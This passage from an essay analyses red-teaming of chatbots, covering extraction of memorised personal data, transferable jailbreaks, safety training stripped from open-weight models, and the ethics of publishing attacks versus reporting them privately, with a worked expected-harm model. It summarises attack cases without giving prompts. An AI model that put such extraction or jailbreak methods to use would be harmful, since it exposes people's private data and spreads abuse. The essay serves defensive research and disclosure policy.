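Needing only one success helps an attacker most when any failure by the model will do. A single screenshot of a chatbot being abusive is enough to embarrass the company behind it. Getting a particular person's address is harder, because neither the GPT-2 attack nor the ChatGPT attack let the attacker choose whose details came out, and the attacker also has to tell real details from invented ones.

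Defenders can also reduce harm without stopping every attack. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, an attacker needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and a defence that cuts the chance per attempt to 1% raises that number to 230. The extra attempts matter if they cost money or get accounts suspended, but they matter very little if the attacker runs the model on their own hardware.

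The cases support the point about unforeseen harms well. Researchers noticed ChatGPT's leak by accident, and the standard test for memorised text largely missed it. Perez and colleagues suggest training one classifier to detect many kinds of harm, but it would still cover only the kinds that somebody had thought to label. Outside researchers made these discoveries, so criminals are not the only outsiders who can find harms a company didn't foresee. A company that suspends researchers' accounts loses a chance to hear about such harms.

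The transfer of attacks between models is a serious problem for toxic output, although it varies by model. The 2023 attack worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Prompts that extract memorised text transfer less easily, because a prompt can't extract a phone number from a model that never memorised it. The extraction method may still work on other models that have memorised different text.

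Perez and colleagues add that prompts which don't transfer can serve as training data for new attacks. DACE later showed, similarly, that training its attacker model against small open-weight models also made it better at attacking commercial chatbots.

### Four advantages for defenders

On the defenders' side, Perez and colleagues list freedom from rate limits, fuller access, inside knowledge and the chance to act first.

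DeepMind could ask its own chatbot half a million questions, while commercial services usually limit how many each customer may send. The later cases suggest this advantage over attackers is small, because the ChatGPT attack was cheap and EvoTox needs few queries. Developers can increase it by lifting the limits for outside testers who report to them, as Perez and colleagues propose.

Fuller access means having the weights and the training data. A developer can check a suspected leak against training text that outsiders cannot search. The developer can also use the target model to write the questions, as DeepMind did. This advantage is large for privacy but smaller for toxicity, because an attacker can recognize an abusive reply by reading it.

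Inside knowledge, such as which kinds of contact details the training data contain, helps a developer decide where to look. Perez and colleagues concede that secrecy gives a model only limited protection, since an attacker can practise on a similar one. The knowledge also doesn't help if the developer ignores it. Scatter Lab knew that its chatbot Lee Luda was quoting private messages and released it anyway.

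Perez and colleagues consider acting first perhaps the most important of the four, because a developer can fix a failure before any attacker finds it. Their study didn't test this, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined a comparable head start in conventional software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed them as quickly as before.

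The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of this fall may reflect the larger number of disclosures. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, and weaker evidence that the head start reduced attacks. The firms could also patch the flaws they found, which is much harder when the flaw is an address that a language model has memorised.

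Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a game-theoretic model in *The Oracle's Gambit* to explain why a head start should help defenders. Defenders have to find a software flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model at the same time preserves that imbalance, but giving it to defenders first offsets it. Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's abilities with a panel of language models, so their results are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. The imbalance is smaller for a commercial chatbot because a filter protects every user as soon as the company switches it on.

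### What remains once the weights are public

Releasing a model's weights gives attackers most of what the defenders had. Attackers can compute gradients, use the target model to write the questions, and send as many queries as their hardware allows. They usually lack the training data needed to confirm a leak, so developers keep part of their advantage on privacy, but they keep almost none on toxicity.

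*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four groups of possible misusers, from ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. One skilled team can remove a model's safety training and post the altered copy online. Ordinary users can then download it and get toxic output without an adversarial prompt.

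The developer therefore has to act before release, and Tse and colleagues regard filtering the training data as one of the most durable defences. Nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model are much weaker, and some have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. This research concerns dangerous knowledge, but the reasoning should also apply to personal data such as a phone number. It applies less well to toxic content, because a model can build a threat out of ordinary words.

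A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, first let selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This lets outsiders look for failures while the developer can still fix them.

### When publishing helps defence more than attack

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest versions of GPT-2 for several months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics used arguments from the same field to call for full release, and two master's students published their own replica to show that withholding the model was futile.

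In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether the comparison with software is sound. They weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Ready-made code extends this zone to less skilled people, and a published model to those who couldn't afford to train one.

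For defenders, it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it spreads. Software does well on these points. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users.

Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to fix more often than software flaws are, because it tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the security value of publishing AI research would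 be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases".

Their examples mostly concern AI used to attack people. An adversarial prompt exploits a flaw in the AI system itself, so the attack tools in the table are closer to software security than those examples are. A company can block a prompt centrally, as it would patch a website, but the underlying weakness usually remains. People who receive threatening messages also can't protect themselves by installing an update.

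Rando and colleagues give another reason to doubt the comparison with software. They see little hope of building defences for language models on firm principles, because neither the harm nor the range of possible attacks is precisely defined. A developer can show that a patch closes a particular hole in a program, but can't prove that a chatbot will never write a threatening message.

Zou and colleagues defended their 2023 release partly by arguing that any dedicated team would have found the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that argument when the team consists of attackers, but not when it consists of other researchers who would publish. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way for a conference to set its rules, but it is less convincing as advice to one researcher, because staying silent protects nobody if ten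 others are about to publish.

Disclosure may not always help in software either. Landolt and colleagues cite work by Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. But *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study that found disclosure makes companies release patches sooner. Mosk's results also support disclosure, at least when the defenders find the flaws themselves.

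Publication can also draw more researchers to attacks than to defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) classified 1,162 citations from 16 review papers and found 1.24 papers on attacks for every paper on defences. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. These ratios make it risky to assume that a published attack will soon lead to a fix. They don't show that there is too little defence research, since one good defence could counter many attacks and a new defence needs strong attacks to test it.

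### Harm beyond what attackers could already do

*Marginal risk* is the harm that something adds beyond what would have happened without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the idea to judge the release of open-weight models, and it applies equally well to attack tools. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
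2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In one analysis of their own, they judged that open-weight models added little risk in the search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. In another, they found a considerable added risk of sexual images of real people being made without consent, because open-weight models had made such images much easier to produce and there was no good way to stop people using the models that were already public.

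The size of the added harm matters more than the percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a tool that increased online abuse by 1% might hurt more people than one that doubled a very small number of privacy leaks.

Much of the criticism of marginal risk concerns the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparing a new model with a world without modern AI from comparing it with the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, each new model may look almost harmless even as the total danger grows. For example, if ten new attack tools are released one after another and each increases successful attacks by 5% over the previous level, together they increase successful attacks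 by 63%.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies' safety policies referred to comparing risk with competitors. Some policies let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues object that weakening safeguards in this case avoids adding misuse risk only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

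A new attack tool can add risk even though jailbreaks already exist. An unskilled attacker may not know about the older jailbreaks, or may find the new tool easier to use. Two tools can also be more harmful together, for instance if one recovers a person's address and the other writes threats to send there.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* also raises a moral objection. It imagines a laboratory whose poor security could cause a pandemic, and argues that the laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to another that is just as careless. A commenter replied that when several developers each pose a very large risk, one more may add little to the total. The post's author accepted that the original arithmetic was too simple but kept the objection, which is about responsibility rather than numbers.

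Marginal risk is still the right measure for predicting what a publication will change, but it doesn't show that the existing level of harm is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits or account for what is lost by withholding something useful.

### A worked example

A simple model illustrates the choice between silence, publication and a private report. Suppose attackers will find a flaw unaided with probability p, and will cause harm H if they know about it. A fix removes a share r of that harm. The numbers below, including H = 100 and p = 0.6, are invented.

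| | Silence | Immediate publication | Private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | pH | (1 − r)H | p(1 − r)H |
| Good fix, r = 0.7 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Poor fix, r = 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 48 |

If the researchers stay silent, attackers have a 60% chance of finding the flaw, so the expected harm is 60 out of a possible 100. If they publish, every attacker learns of the flaw, but a good fix prevents 70% of the harm and leaves 30. If they report it privately, the fix is in place and attackers have only a 60% chance of finding the flaw, so the expected harm is 18.

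With a poor fix, publication is worse than silence. The two are equal when

r = 1 − p

so with p = 0.6, publication beats silence only if the fix removes more than 40% of the harm. The private report always gives the lowest figure as long as p and r are between 0 and 1. This follows directly from the assumptions, because the private report gets the full benefit of the fix without telling any attackers.

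In practice, r is hard to estimate. The fix may remove nearly all the harm from the reported prompt but hardly any from similar prompts. The unannounced updates that Rando and colleagues describe can make it impossible for outsiders to tell how much harm the fix removed.

The model also assumes that the company acts on a private report. If it does so with probability s, the expected harm becomes

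p(1 − sr)H

With a good fix, immediate publication is then better whenever s is below about 71%, assuming publicity forces the company to act. With a poor fix, a private report is better than publication even if the company ignores it, because 60 is less than 80. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a harder dilemma, in which the company may respond with legal threats and nobody knows when attackers will find the flaw. Researchers who expect such threats have a reason to publish without warning the company.

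Lessons for other developers are also missing. Suppose six companies have the same flaw, each with the same numbers and a good fix. Telling only one of them leaves an expected harm of 18 + 5 × 60 = 318, while publication gives 6 × 30 = 180. Telling all six privately gives 108, which is a good reason to warn every company that may be affected. But researchers can't always identify them all, and publication reaches the ones they miss, as when Google used the ChatGPT attack to test Gemini.

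p also rises while a company works on a fix. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that the Chromium browser's developers patched flaws much more slowly in finished releases than in development versions, which gave other people more time to find the same flaws. An economic model by Arora and colleagues, which Landolt and colleagues summarise, supports a deadline long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. Researchers who give 90 days' notice follow this reasoning, though the model covers patches for ordinary software.

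Publication may not reach or interest every attacker. If it raises the chance that attackers use the flaw from 60% to only 70%, publishing with a poor fix gives an expected harm of 56, slightly less than staying silent. Such a small increase is plausible because there is no known misuse of research tools, but a convenient program could make the increase much larger.

### Why privacy and toxicity can call for different decisions

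People can easily get abusive text without an attack tool, either by writing it themselves or by downloading a model with its safety training removed. In the worked example, this puts p close to 1. With p = 0.95, keeping the attack secret gives an expected harm of 95, and publishing it gives 80 even with the poor fix. Secrecy would protect almost nobody, while publication could help developers make their chatbots less abusive.

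Memorised personal data can be much harder to get. If attackers have only a 10% chance of finding a way to extract it, the expected harm is 10 with silence, 30 with publication and the good fix, and 80 with publication and the poor fix. A private report reduces it to 3 with the good fix or 8 with the poor one. These figures can't be used to judge which harm is worse, because H = 100 may stand for very different amounts of suffering in the two cases.

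A late fix also helps less with privacy leaks than with toxic content. Making a chatbot less abusive benefits people who use it afterward, but retraining a model can't undo the leak of a medical history that a stranger has already copied. The harm may continue for years, since a person can change a phone number but not a past diagnosis.

There are exceptions on both sides. Publishing the GPT-2 attack added little harm, because most of the data were still on the public web. Some toxic output is hard to produce without help, such as thousands of convincing threats that each mention something true about the recipient. The sexual images in Microsoft's case did far more harm than a typed insult, and the people shown in them can't take back the copies.

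A researcher with a new way to make chatbots insult people can usually publish the method soon after warning the companies, and a collection of the outputs it produces may help them retrain their models. The case for waiting, and for publishing only the number of people affected, is stronger for an extraction attack. Suppose a hospital has released the weights of a model trained on patient records, and a researcher finds that the model can reproduce those records. The hospital can't recall the copies already downloaded, but if the researcher waits, it can stop further downloads and warn its patients before the attack becomes public.
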